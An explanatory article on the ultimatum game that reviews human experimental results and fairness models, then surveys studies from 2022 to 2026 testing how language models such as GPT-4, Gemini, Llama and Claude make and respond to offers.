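# Language models playing the ultimatum game

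## The ultimatum game and how people play it

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder accepts, both collect their shares, and otherwise neither gets anything. The economists Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with the game in 1982. Economists and psychologists have used it ever since to study fairness, because people reliably play it differently than someone who cared only about money would.

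Since 2022, researchers have also tested large language models on the game. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Some studies test whether a model can predict what people do in the game, perhaps well enough to replace human subjects in experiments. Others examine what a model does when it makes the decision itself. The two questions are easy to confuse because the output in both cases is a dollar figure or the word "accept", but a model could predict people's decisions well and still make very different ones itself. Both kinds of result are hard to interpret without data on how people play.

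### The rules and the equilibrium

In a simple example, two players divide $10, usually called the pie, in whole dollars. The proposer offers the responder $3. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the other $7. If the responder rejects the offer, the experimenter keeps the $10. The players are normally strangers who play once and cannot haggle. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) compare the game to a monopolist setting a price, or to any bargain that one side can only accept or reject.

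Game theorists solve the game by working backwards from the responder's decision. A responder who cares only about their own money accepts $3 because it is more than nothing, and would accept $1 for the same reason. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. This outcome is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. A responder might announce that they will refuse anything under $5, and a proposer who believed it would offer $5. But if the proposer offers $1 anyway, refusing would cost the responder a dollar and gain them nothing. A purely selfish responder would therefore accept, so the proposer can ignore the announcement.

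*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) states that the prediction assumes both players maximise their own payoff and that this is common knowledge between them. Even a selfish proposer has a reason to offer more if they suspect that the responder does not simply maximise their own payoff, so a generous offer does not show that the proposer cares about anyone else. Refusing a dollar is harder to explain by pure self-interest, at least in a single anonymous game, where the responder has no reputation to build.

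### What people offer and what they reject

People do not play the equilibrium. In the 1982 experiment, proposers offered on average 36.7 percent of pies worth between 4 and 10 German marks, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Later studies found similar results. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4 percent on average and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. The most common offer is an equal split, but a minority of lower offers pulls the mean down. According to Henrich (2000), responders often reject offers below about 20 percent of the pie. *Social preferences across different populations*, a joint meta-analysis of this game and a closely related game, found that most responders reject offers at or below that level.

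The 16 percent figure is the share of actual offers that responders refused. Because most proposers avoid low offers, it is a poor guide to how responders would treat an offer of $1. To find that out, an experimenter can ask responders in advance for the smallest offer they would accept, which is their rejection threshold. Economists call this the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that under this method proposers offered more and responders were less willing to accept. So even with people, asking for a threshold and making one concrete offer measure somewhat different things.

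Average offers in some groups are well above or below 40 percent. Henrich's 21 participants in the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 percent on average, and 11 participants in a Japanese study offered 51 percent, though both groups were small. In the pooled data, responders' behavior differed between regions, but proposers' offers did not clearly differ. Of the 75 pooled results, 28 came from the United States, and 64 percent came from groups made up mostly of economics or business students.

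### Does the size of the pie matter?

Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) point out in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* that the equilibrium is the same for $10 as for $10,000. Common sense suggests that responders would behave differently, because refusing a month's wages to make a point costs them far more than refusing $1. Few laboratories can afford to test this, so Andersen and co-authors ran the game in villages in Northeast India, where 916 people played for pies of 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. The largest was worth about $410 at the time. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, give the range as roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages.

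If nearly everyone offers close to half, there are too few low offers to show how responders treat them. Andersen and colleagues therefore told proposers that the rational decision was to make the lowest possible positive offer, and almost all offers were under 30 percent, according to the later stakes experiment *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth*. As the pie grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it, though more rupees. The main result was that responders were less likely to reject the same proportion of a larger pie. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a short outline of the study, reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, and one of 24 at 20,000 rupees.

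The one-in-24 figure rests on only 24 decisions, and because of the coaching, the Indian offers don't show what proposers do when left alone. The wider evidence suggests that stakes have almost no effect on offers. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that higher stakes shifted ultimatum offers by 0.02 standard deviations. Oosterbeek and co-authors found a significant decline in the share offered as the pie grew, but the drop from the smallest pie in their data to the largest was less than 6 percentage points. Very large sums seem to affect responders' decisions rather than proposers' offers.

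### Inequity aversion and the rejection threshold

Why would anyone refuse free money? The best-known formal answer comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to avoid them. This is inequity aversion. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, write the model as a utility function with two cases:

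- When you get less than the other player: utility = own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff)
- When you get at least as much: utility = own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff)

The weight α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead.

A rejection threshold follows in a few lines. Let the pie be 1 and let the proposer offer a share s smaller than one half. If the responder accepts, they get s and the proposer gets 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is at least equal, and is worth 0. The responder accepts when

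s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, when s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

With α = 0 the threshold is zero, which is the selfish prediction. With α = 1 it is one third, so the responder rejects anything less than $3.33 of $10. The threshold never exceeds one half, so no responder in this model rejects an equal split. Corazzini and co-authors give typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. That range for α implies thresholds between 27 and 33 percent of the pie. Individuals vary a good deal. For example, a person who accepts $2 out of $10 has an α of at most one third.

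The threshold is a share of the pie, whatever the pie's size, so the model can't account for what happened in India, where responders accepted small shares once the shares were worth enough. Researchers also disagree about what α stands for, and have variously explained rejections by spite, reciprocity, anger, frustration and a concern for fairness. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat dislike of being behind as equivalent to spite, in the sense of putting a negative weight on the other player's payoff. In their own model, which adds moral concerns, only people with some of this spite reject positive offers. They point to earlier experiments that found two kinds of people with high thresholds, who can't be told apart by a refusal alone: those who give generously when nothing forces them to, and those who give nothing.

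### Why a selfish proposer may offer nearly half

Proposers' behavior is just as hard to interpret. For example, a proposer might care only about money but expect some responders to refuse low offers. The proposer's expected payoff is the amount they keep multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts. The acceptance rates below are invented for illustration.

| Offer out of $10 | Chance of acceptance (invented) | Proposer keeps | Expected payoff |
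|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $9 | $0.90 |
| $3 | 50% | $7 | $3.50 |
| $4 | 85% | $6 | $5.10 |
| $5 | 99% | $5 | $4.95 |

The equilibrium offer of $1 has the lowest expected payoff of the four. The best offer is $4, which is also the human average, and an equal split earns the proposer only 15 cents less on average. If responders accepted $4 just 80 percent of the time, its expected payoff would drop to $4.80 and a purely selfish proposer would offer half. A proposer who dislikes risk might prefer the equal split anyway, since it is almost certain to be accepted. A near-equal offer can therefore come from a taste for fairness, an estimate of what the responder will accept, or both.

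The dictator game helps to separate these motives. It is the same split, but the responder can't reject it, so a selfish proposer, now called the dictator, gives nothing. Larney and co-authors, drawing on a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, report that dictators give 28.3 percent on average and that 36 percent of them give nothing. Ultimatum offers average around 40 percent, which suggests that fear of rejection explains some of what proposers offer, but that a good part of it has other motives. The two averages come from different sets of studies, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of that fear. A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of subject in both games, with nearly identical instructions.

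The dictator game also shows a weakness in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. A dictator who gives a share g, up to one half, has utility (1 − g) − β(1 − 2g). This is linear in g, falling when β is below one half and rising when β is above it, so the model predicts that dictators give either nothing or exactly half. Many people give something in between, so a β computed from someone's average offer is best taken as a rough index of generosity. It is even rougher in the ultimatum game, where fear of rejection also affects the offer.

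### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text, the prompt, and computes a probability for each word that might come next. There are two main ways to turn these probabilities into a move in the game.

In the first role, the model continues a text about somebody else. For *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) wrote short scenarios, such as one in which a Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers $4 of it to a Ms. Huang. The text explains the rules and stops just before Ms. Huang decides. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "accept" and "reject", and changed the names to create many fictional participants. The model is a simulated subject, and its output is a prediction about people that an experimenter can check against what people did.

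The second way is to ask the model directly for its own choice. Polachek and colleagues gave models the instructions that the Indian proposers had received, with small additions, and told them to return only a number. In another version they added a sentence telling the model to imitate human behaviour, which made the question one about prediction again. Because a model's output is partly random, researchers repeat each prompt many times, here 150 times per condition. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words appear. The 150 answers are repeated draws from one system, so their spread does not measure the differences among 150 people.

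Researchers can give a model playing the responder one offer at a time or ask it to name a threshold. They can also work out a threshold from many single answers. Corazzini and colleagues repeated each case 100 times and took the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. Rearranging the earlier formula as α = s / (1 − 2s) then gives an estimate of inequity aversion. A threshold of 20 percent gives an α of 0.33, one of 30 percent gives 0.75, and one of 40 percent gives 2, so with a $10 pie and whole-dollar offers, a $1 increase in the threshold can more than double the estimate. If a model accepts every positive offer, the data yield only an upper limit for α.

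A language model that rejects a $2 offer gives up nothing, because no real money is at stake. The human averages describe people who stood to lose real money by refusing, since both large meta-analyses of human play excluded studies with hypothetical stakes.

The way companies train these models also complicates the comparison. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it to be helpful and harmless, often by using human ratings of its answers. This alignment training may change how the model plays. Aher and colleagues note that it may also conflict with simulating people, because a model that showed no differences between men and women could not reproduce such differences where experiments on people have found them. Another problem is contamination, which occurs when the training text contains descriptions of the experiment or its results. Aher and colleagues consider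 this almost certain for the ultimatum game. A model that offers $4 out of $10 may simply be repeating a published average. Changing the amount being divided or the rules until the remembered answer no longer fits is a partial safeguard.

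## The first studies, 2022 to 2024: GPT models compared with human players

Two early studies tested OpenAI models in the ultimatum game, each in a different role. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had models continue stories about other people, in a 2022 preprint published in final form in 2023. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, told the models that they were players and asked for their moves. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published that study in February 2024. Neither experiment can now be repeated on the original models, because OpenAI withdrew those in the first study in January 2024 and shut down the second study's version of GPT-4 in March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models.

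### Ten thousand pairs of simulated players

Aher and colleagues called their method a Turing Experiment. It checks whether a model can reproduce the results of a study on many human subjects, including the differences among them, whereas in an ordinary Turing test a machine has to pass for one person.

In the ultimatum game, each simulated subject was just a title and a surname. The researchers took 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups, and put "Mr." or "Ms." in front of them. They paired each surname with five others, one from each group, in all four combinations of titles, giving 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 pairs. They ran every pair through eleven versions of the scenario about Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner, one for each whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

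Aher and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" to add up to one. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.57, "reject" 0.38, and invalid continuations the remaining 0.05, the simulated Ms. Huang accepts 60 percent of the time. The researchers recommend rewording a prompt until the probability of invalid continuations is small, and only then running the full experiment and looking at the outcome. Otherwise a researcher could keep rewording the prompt until the acceptance rates looked human, and the match would not be evidence that the model behaves like people.

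The study tested five models of increasing size, labeled LM-1 to LM-5. Only LM-5, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, reacted to the size of the offer as people do. Its simulated responders almost always accepted half the money or more, and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The size of the offer had little effect on the smaller models. LM-1 and LM-2 nearly always accepted, LM-3 nearly always rejected, and 60 percent of LM-4's responders accepted $0.

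In another experiment in the same paper, Aher and colleagues had models simulate people answering general-knowledge questions, on which real people's guesses vary widely. With the newest models, including GPT-4, at least the middle half of the simulated answers to every question were exactly right. This is evidence against the researchers' expectation that larger models would simulate people better. They ran the newest models only on this quiz, so the paper has no ultimatum game result for GPT-4.

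### What the matching curve hides

The names had a consistent effect across offers. Name pairs with a high chance of acceptance at $2 also tended to have a high chance at $3, and correlations among offers from $1 to $4 were above 0.9. Aher and colleagues take this as support for using names to represent different individuals.

Much of the difference, however, came from the titles. At an offer of $2, simulated men accepted about 60 percent of the time when the proposer was a woman, while simulated women accepted about 20 percent of the time when the proposer was a man. The two sets of pairs hardly overlapped. Experiments on people have often found gender differences in this game, but not consistent ones, so a gap of 40 percentage points is a doubtful prediction. Averaging also hides the gap, because groups at 60 and 20 percent have the same average as two groups at 40 percent. LM-5's averaged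 curve could therefore look human even if its simulated men and women behaved unlike real ones. Aher and colleagues warn that a model may reflect the biases of the people who wrote its training text rather than the behavior of the population.

The human data were also limited. Aher and colleagues used summary findings from two reference-book chapters rather than individual decisions, so LM-5 matched only the general pattern that people almost always accept half the total and rarely accept a tenth or less. The models' training data may also have included chapters like these. To guard against this in their other three experiments, the researchers wrote new material, including quiz questions and a scenario about obeying cruel orders. They didn't write a new variant of the ultimatum game, so contamination remains a possible explanation for LM-5's match. The smaller models' failure to match human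 behavior doesn't rule this out, since they may have memorized less. Later researchers tested for memorization by changing the payoffs.

### A Turing test without a judge

Mei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six games, with 30 sessions for each role. In the ultimatum game, the proposer offered a share of $100 and the responder named the lowest offer it would accept. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who played the games on MobLab, a teaching platform, between 2015 and 2023.

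In a standard Turing test a person converses with a human and a machine and guesses which is which. Three AI systems passed a test of that sort in Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The behavioral Turing test of Mei and colleagues has no judge and no conversation. It works like this:

1. Draw one of the chatbot's choices at random, say an offer of $50.
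2. Draw one human choice from the same role, say an offer of $30.
3. Look up how common each choice is among the human players. The more common one counts as more human. If they are equally common, usually because they are the same choice, the round is a tie.
4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and count the results.

As a benchmark, the researchers also matched humans against other humans, which should produce about as many wins as losses.

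| Role and player | More typical than the human draw | Tie | Less typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer: GPT-4 | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Proposer: GPT-3.5 | 34.9% | 19.5% | 45.6% |
| Proposer: human | 39.6% | 20.6% | 39.8% |
| Responder: GPT-4 | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Responder: GPT-3.5 | 23.9% | 12.8% | 63.3% |
| Responder: human | 41.3% | 18.1% | 40.7% |

On average across all the games and roles, GPT-4 won 45.2 percent of rounds and lost 31.3 percent, while GPT-3.5 lost more rounds than it won. Mei and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 passes the test but GPT-3.5 does not.

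GPT-4 scored higher than the human players as a proposer because it offered $50 every time, and $50 is the most common human offer. The scoring rule rewards typical offers, so GPT-4 could only win or tie. It tied about a third of the time because about a third of the human proposers had also offered $50. A program that always printed "50" would have earned the same score. A program that perfectly reproduced the distribution of human offers would have earned only the human score, because many human offers are less typical.

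Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who knew how the AI plays would catch a machine that always makes the most common human choice, and the machine would lose every round. They preferred the simpler rule because Turing's interrogator had no such knowledge. They also point out that 30 sessions with one chatbot resemble one person answering 30 times, so the lack of variety is unsurprising. This defense is fair, but it narrows the claim. A person might well have made GPT-4's offer, but that is no evidence that repeated sessions with GPT-4 could replace a group of people.

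### Half for the other player, often $1 for itself

GPT-4 also gave $50 in every session of the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, so its even split in the ultimatum game need not be an attempt to avoid rejection. GPT-3.5 behaved more like people in that it gave less when rejection was impossible, averaging $45.20 in the ultimatum game and $35.20 in the dictator game. Human dictators on the platform gave $25.68 on average.

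As a responder, GPT-3.5 most often set $30 as the lowest offer it would accept. GPT-4's thresholds clustered at $1, its most common answer, and at $50. Fewer than a fifth of the human players would have accepted $1. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a $1 threshold, or 1 percent of the total, implies an inequity aversion α of about 0.01. A $50 threshold, exactly half the total, is a limit that no finite α reaches. GPT-4 gave both answers to the same prompt, so an average threshold would describe neither.

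Small changes to the prompt shifted these thresholds:

- When the prompt mentioned the proposer's gender, GPT-4 asked for more on average. It made no clear difference whether the proposer was male or female.
- When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was a mathematician and listed a mathematician's duties, the thresholds gathered at $1. As a legislator it asked for $50 in most sessions. The first shift was statistically significant but the second was not.
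- When GPT-4 had already played the proposer in the same session, its median threshold was $15, with the cluster at $50 moving down towards $20. This change was also significant.

GPT-4 still offered $50 after playing the responder first, whereas GPT-3.5 increased its offers. None of the occupations significantly changed GPT-4's offers.

The mathematician result suggests that the two clusters may reflect two ideas that are surely common in training text, the economics textbook advice to accept any positive offer and the everyday view that an even split is fair. The prompt may affect which idea the model follows. Words such as "nothing", "better" and "something" stood out in the responders' replies, which fits the textbook advice. This explanation is only a guess, since the experiment did not examine how the model arrived at its answers.

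### Was GPT-4 fairer than people?

Both universities presented the results as good news about the chatbot's character. Their announcements were the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* and the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024). The paper gives some support for this. GPT-4 shared more than people did in the dictator game, and it cooperated more often in other games. Mei and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player seemed to put on the two payoffs, using the formula

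utility = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff.

A purely selfish player has b = 1, a purely selfless one has b = 0, and a player with b = 0.5 maximizes the players' combined payoff. For each value of b, the researchers calculated how far a player's choices fell short of the best possible result against human partners. Across all the games, b = 0.5 fitted both models best, and b = 0.6 fitted people best.

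When both payoffs get equal weight (b = 0.5), utility in this formula depends only on the total, so the weight does not show a preference for equal shares. A dictator who keeps all $100 gets the same utility as one who gives half away, and b = 0.5 fits every possible choice in the dictator game perfectly. Mei and colleagues acknowledged this problem and repeated the estimate with a second formula, based on square roots, in which the division matters. The models' errors were still low around equal weights, while the best-fitting weight for people became somewhat more selfish.

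For the ultimatum game alone, the best fit was b = 1, which represents pure self-interest. This is weak evidence of selfishness, for a different reason in each role.

Offering half was profitable for a proposer facing these students. GPT-4's offers would have earned it $45.98 on average, against $33.51 for the human proposers. The first figure implies that 92 percent of human responders would accept $50. GPT-4's offers fitted every weight from 0.6 to 1 about equally well, so we can't tell from them whether it gave any weight to the partner's payoff. The invented payoff table for a selfish proposer illustrated the same point, which also holds with these students' real thresholds.

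No value of b can explain why a responder refuses a positive offer. Rejecting has a utility of zero, while accepting gives at least one player money and takes none from the other, so accepting is never worse, whatever the weight. Any threshold above the minimum therefore counts as an error. The error is smallest at b = 1 because a selfish player who refuses $10 loses only $10, while a selfless one loses the partner's $90. A second estimation method also put b at 1 for people, even though people refuse low offers. The formula can't describe refusals because it has no term like α, a penalty for getting less than the other player.

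GPT-4 could reasonably be called "fairer than people" for what it gave away as a dictator, but not for its choices as a responder, when it was often willing to accept a split that most of the students would have rejected. Someone who thinks fairness includes refusing to be treated unfairly would call those answers less fair than the human ones.

Mei and colleagues were more cautious than the headlines. They describe their results as illustrations of a method, based on two chatbots at one point in time and compared mainly with students, and they call their work on framing and prior roles "far from systematic". Matthew Jackson, a co-author, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that it was unclear how stable the behavior would be. Mei told the University of Michigan School of Information that the chatbots' preferences were much narrower than people's.

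### The same test on other companies' models

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, widened the comparison to models from five companies, which played the same games and gave 50 answers per role. Most of the models offered half as proposers, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered the responder between $90 and $99 in many of its answers. In the behavioral Turing test, Gemini's offers were less typical of human play than a randomly drawn human offer in 82.5 percent of rounds. Extreme generosity is not humanlike, which is another reason to distinguish passing as human from being nicer than humans. Gemini's generosity was also inconsistent across games, since it often split the money evenly in the dictator game.

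The models differed even more as responders. Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, required $50 almost every time, and its choices were more typical than the human draw in 51.9 percent of rounds and less typical in 24.1 percent. Choices by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, were less typical in 81.7 percent. Llama's responder score was the best of the five, so this role has the same problem as the proposer's, because a model can score well without showing the variety found in people.

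Xie and colleagues concluded that the test has "inherent limitations" as a measure of the whole range of behavior, and added a second test that measures how far the choices in one distribution would have to move, on average, to turn it into another. Over all the games, the five leading models were between 20 and 24 units away from the human players, while Llama and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.45 units from each other. Of all the versions tested, an older GPT-3.5 model matched people best, probably because its answers were more varied, though it was still not a close match.

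## Newer models, 2025 to 2026: what they offer and what they refuse

GPT-4 offered an even split in every session, but that fairness doesn't generalize to later models. Their average offers range from almost nothing to almost the whole sum, and a few words in the prompt can shift the same model's average offer across most of that range.

### Six models, four pies

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, the economists Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models on pies of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The other player was either a person or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a human user. They ran each combination at least 50 times. The prompts explained the rules in two sentences without naming the game, then asked how much to propose and why. Separate prompts asked for the lowest share worth accepting.

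| Model | Size (parameters) | Average offer | Average stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | undisclosed | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 32 billion | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes. In "Spock" mode, named after the Star Trek character, a model maximizes its own money. In "human" mode, it makes roughly equal offers and refuses low ones. In "altruistic" mode, it gives away well over half, which people seldom do. Most of the models switched between modes as the situation changed.

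Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the two smallest made the highest average offers. Results from such small models are weak evidence about the large commercial models that companies might use to negotiate. The thresholds should also be interpreted cautiously, because they come from the models' statements, not from decisions to accept or reject actual offers. If these thresholds are accurate, Mistral's implies an inequity aversion α of about 7, far above the typical human range, while GPT-5 mini's implies almost no inequity aversion.

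### What moves the offer

Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the pie grew. For each tenfold increase in the pie, the share fell by 13 percentage points for the small Llama and by 5 to 9 points for the large Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. It did not change for GPT-5 mini, and it rose for Gemma. Araujo and Uhlig describe the falling shares as a move towards the rational benchmark, but the equilibrium doesn't depend on the size of the pie, and the share people offer barely changes with it.

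Offers also depended on whether the other player was a person or an AI. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs, and the small Llama, GPT-5 mini and Mistral also offered people more. But Gemma offered people 24 points less.

The averages in the table hide the odd ways these effects combine. According to the paper's regressions, Gemma offered half of $10 but only about 5 percent of $10,000 when playing for itself against another AI. When it advised a person who faced an AI, it recommended offering almost nothing from $10 and about 86 percent of $10,000. Neither pattern looks like a stable attitude to fairness, and the overall average of 23 percent describes neither. Yet the answers were not random, since pie size and player types together account for 84 to 94 percent of the variation in offers from DeepSeek, Gemma and the two Llamas, but much less of it for GPT-5 mini and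 Mistral.

The large Llama's offers differed most between playing for itself and advising a person. With $10 to split and an AI as the other player, it offered about 92 percent when it played for itself and about 20 percent when it advised a person. The prompts were nearly identical, except that the first said "You have $10" while the second said "I have $10" and asked for help. An assistant trained to serve its user might well protect the user's money and treat its own as worthless. The answer form may also have contributed, because the prompt used "distribute" for dividing the whole sum, while the form used it for the other player's share. A model that entered the whole $10 under "distribute" may have misread the form.

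### Generosity as insurance

Many of the models justified generous offers as a way to avoid rejection, which they treated as the main danger. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9 for this reason. The models often mentioned fairness too, but mostly as a way to get the offer accepted, and some kept using the word after they had moved away from equal splits. The abstract of the paper's National Bureau of Economic Research version, *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026), goes further, stating that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

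The evidence does not establish that models make generous offers to insure against rejection. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason does not reliably show how it arrived at its number. Insurance also poorly explains the most extreme offers, because a proposer who gives away the entire pie gets nothing even if the responder accepts. The large Llama came close to doing this when it played against another AI.

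Araujo and Uhlig also found that models misused game theory, for example by calling the game zero-sum. They count the claim that an altruistic split is a Nash equilibrium as an error, but this claim can be correct. A Nash equilibrium only requires each player's plan to be a best reply to the other's. If a responder plans to refuse anything under $9, offering $9 is the proposer's best reply. The stricter subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes the responder's plan because it depends on an empty threat.

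### How much money did the models give up?

To measure the cost of these offers, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts 25 percent or more and rejects anything less. With a $100 pie, the proposer's best possible result is then $75. The forgone payoff is the share of this $75 that the proposer fails to collect:

- A proposer who offers $50 keeps $50 and forgoes a third.
- A proposer who offers $80 keeps $20 and forgoes 73 percent.
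- A proposer who offers $24 gets a rejection and forgoes everything.

When the responder was an AI, Araujo and Uhlig used the model's average stated threshold instead of 25 percent. When playing for themselves against a person, five of the six models gave up between 60 and 97 percent of the maximum. Araujo and Uhlig see this as possible evidence that alignment training makes models too accommodating to bargain well.

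GPT-5 mini, by contrast, lost money in this calculation by offering people too little, about 18 percent on average. The sharp cutoff exaggerates such losses, since some real people would accept 18 percent. The most extreme loss, 96 percent, came when GPT-5 mini advised a person who faced an AI, even though its average offer and its own average threshold were both under 1 percent of the pie. Nearly all of its offers must have fallen just short of the threshold, which the formula counts as a total loss.

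The benchmark is also demanding because it assumes the proposer knows the exact threshold. By this measure, an even split earns a third less than the maximum, although GPT-4's even splits were profitable against the students' real thresholds. The large Llama loses money under any assumption by offering nearly everything, but the more moderate offers may just reflect caution.

### Does the threat of rejection matter?

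A direct way to check for insurance is to remove the responder's right to reject. Polachek and colleagues did this by having ten models play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, with five pies from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The paper's text misnames some models. According to its list of technical identifiers, the model it calls GPT-5.1 was GPT-5, and the one it calls Opus 4.1 was Claude Opus 4.5. The table below uses the corrected names and averages the paper's results over the five pies.

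| Model | Dictator game: share given | Ultimatum game: share offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

Only the first five models, like people, offered more when the other player could reject the offer. The reasons for their offers seem to differ. Opus 4.5 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, where the other player can't reject, so nearly all of its ultimatum offer looks strategic. GPT-5 gave away a third of the money in the dictator game, which suggests that most of its ultimatum offer had little to do with the risk of rejection.

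The other five models gave more when the other player couldn't reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. The result is hard to explain by any mix of generosity and caution, since a risk of rejection is no reason to offer less. But the two games' instructions also differed. Both versions, following the Indian experiment, pointed out that the smallest offer could earn the proposer the most. The ultimatum version also explained at length why a responder who wants money should accept anything. A model that followed this advice would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules. GPT-4 offered half under plainer instructions in the earlier study and 22 percent here, so the advice may well have had a large effect.

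Coaching also affects the comparison with people. The Indian villagers who made offers had received the same advice, and they offered 19 percent on average. Four models averaged clearly more than this at every, or nearly every, pie size the villagers had played for, but the advice may simply have influenced the models less. The villagers' offers fell steadily from 24 percent of the smallest pie to 12 percent of the largest. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell at every step, from 6 percent to zero. Opus 4.5's offers rose from 23 percent to 37, fell to 8, then rose to about 13.

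Two other details in the prompt had effects that would be surprising if the models had settled preferences. Nine models offered less when told they already owned 493 rupees, whereas earlier earnings had made no significant difference among the villagers. All the prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, which mixes the model's own choice with a prediction about people. Repeating that instruction near the end raised Kimi K1.5's offers by an estimated 30 percentage points and Opus 4.5's by 21. It lowered the offers of Sonnet 4.5, which then offered exactly 30 percent every time.

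### Do developers have a house style?

Some of the variation may depend on which company made the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the ultimatum game with 100 tokens. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The study is the most up to date of these experiments, with models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

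The ultimatum result is a small part of the study, and the paper doesn't report individual models' offers. The most advanced models played against each fixed opponent strategy once. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the paper doesn't list the ultimatum game as an exception. If the same players met repeatedly, a proposer could benefit from building goodwill, unlike in a single anonymous game.

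A company's name is also not enough to predict an offer without knowing the exact model and the wording of the game. Affonso tested Claude Opus 4.5, as did Polachek and colleagues. It was among the models that offered 40 to 50 percent in the first study, but it averaged 19 percent with the Indian instructions. Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, offered almost twice as much under those instructions and gave away 41 percent as a dictator, against Opus's 3 percent. OpenAI's models vary too, with GPT-5 at 45 percent in one study and the smaller GPT-5 mini at 7.5 percent in another.

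### Where do the norms come from?

Researchers have suggested that the fairness that models do show comes from human writing, alignment training or calculation during the game. All three could contribute.

Corazzini and colleagues attribute their model's behaviour to human writing, but they did not test where it came from. The model, Google's Gemma-7B, offered between 46 and 48 percent in versions that gave the players a gender, and as a responder it accepted almost any positive offer. Human writing could teach a model to value equal shares, but it also contains the results of ultimatum experiments, which a model could draw on. Polachek and colleagues printed two examples of this from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning included the findings that proposers in experiments often offer 30 to 40 percent and that people often reject less than 20 percent.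 It weighed these figures against the advice to offer the minimum, and settled on 5 rupees out of 20 in the first example and leaned towards 5 in the second. These examples are not typical, since its most common offer was a single rupee. But they show the model combining remembered results with calculation, which is a reason to doubt Araujo and Uhlig's view that copying published results plays little or no role. That view rests on the short reasons their models gave, and a model can use a remembered number without mentioning its source. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also found signs of a memorized threshold in responders.

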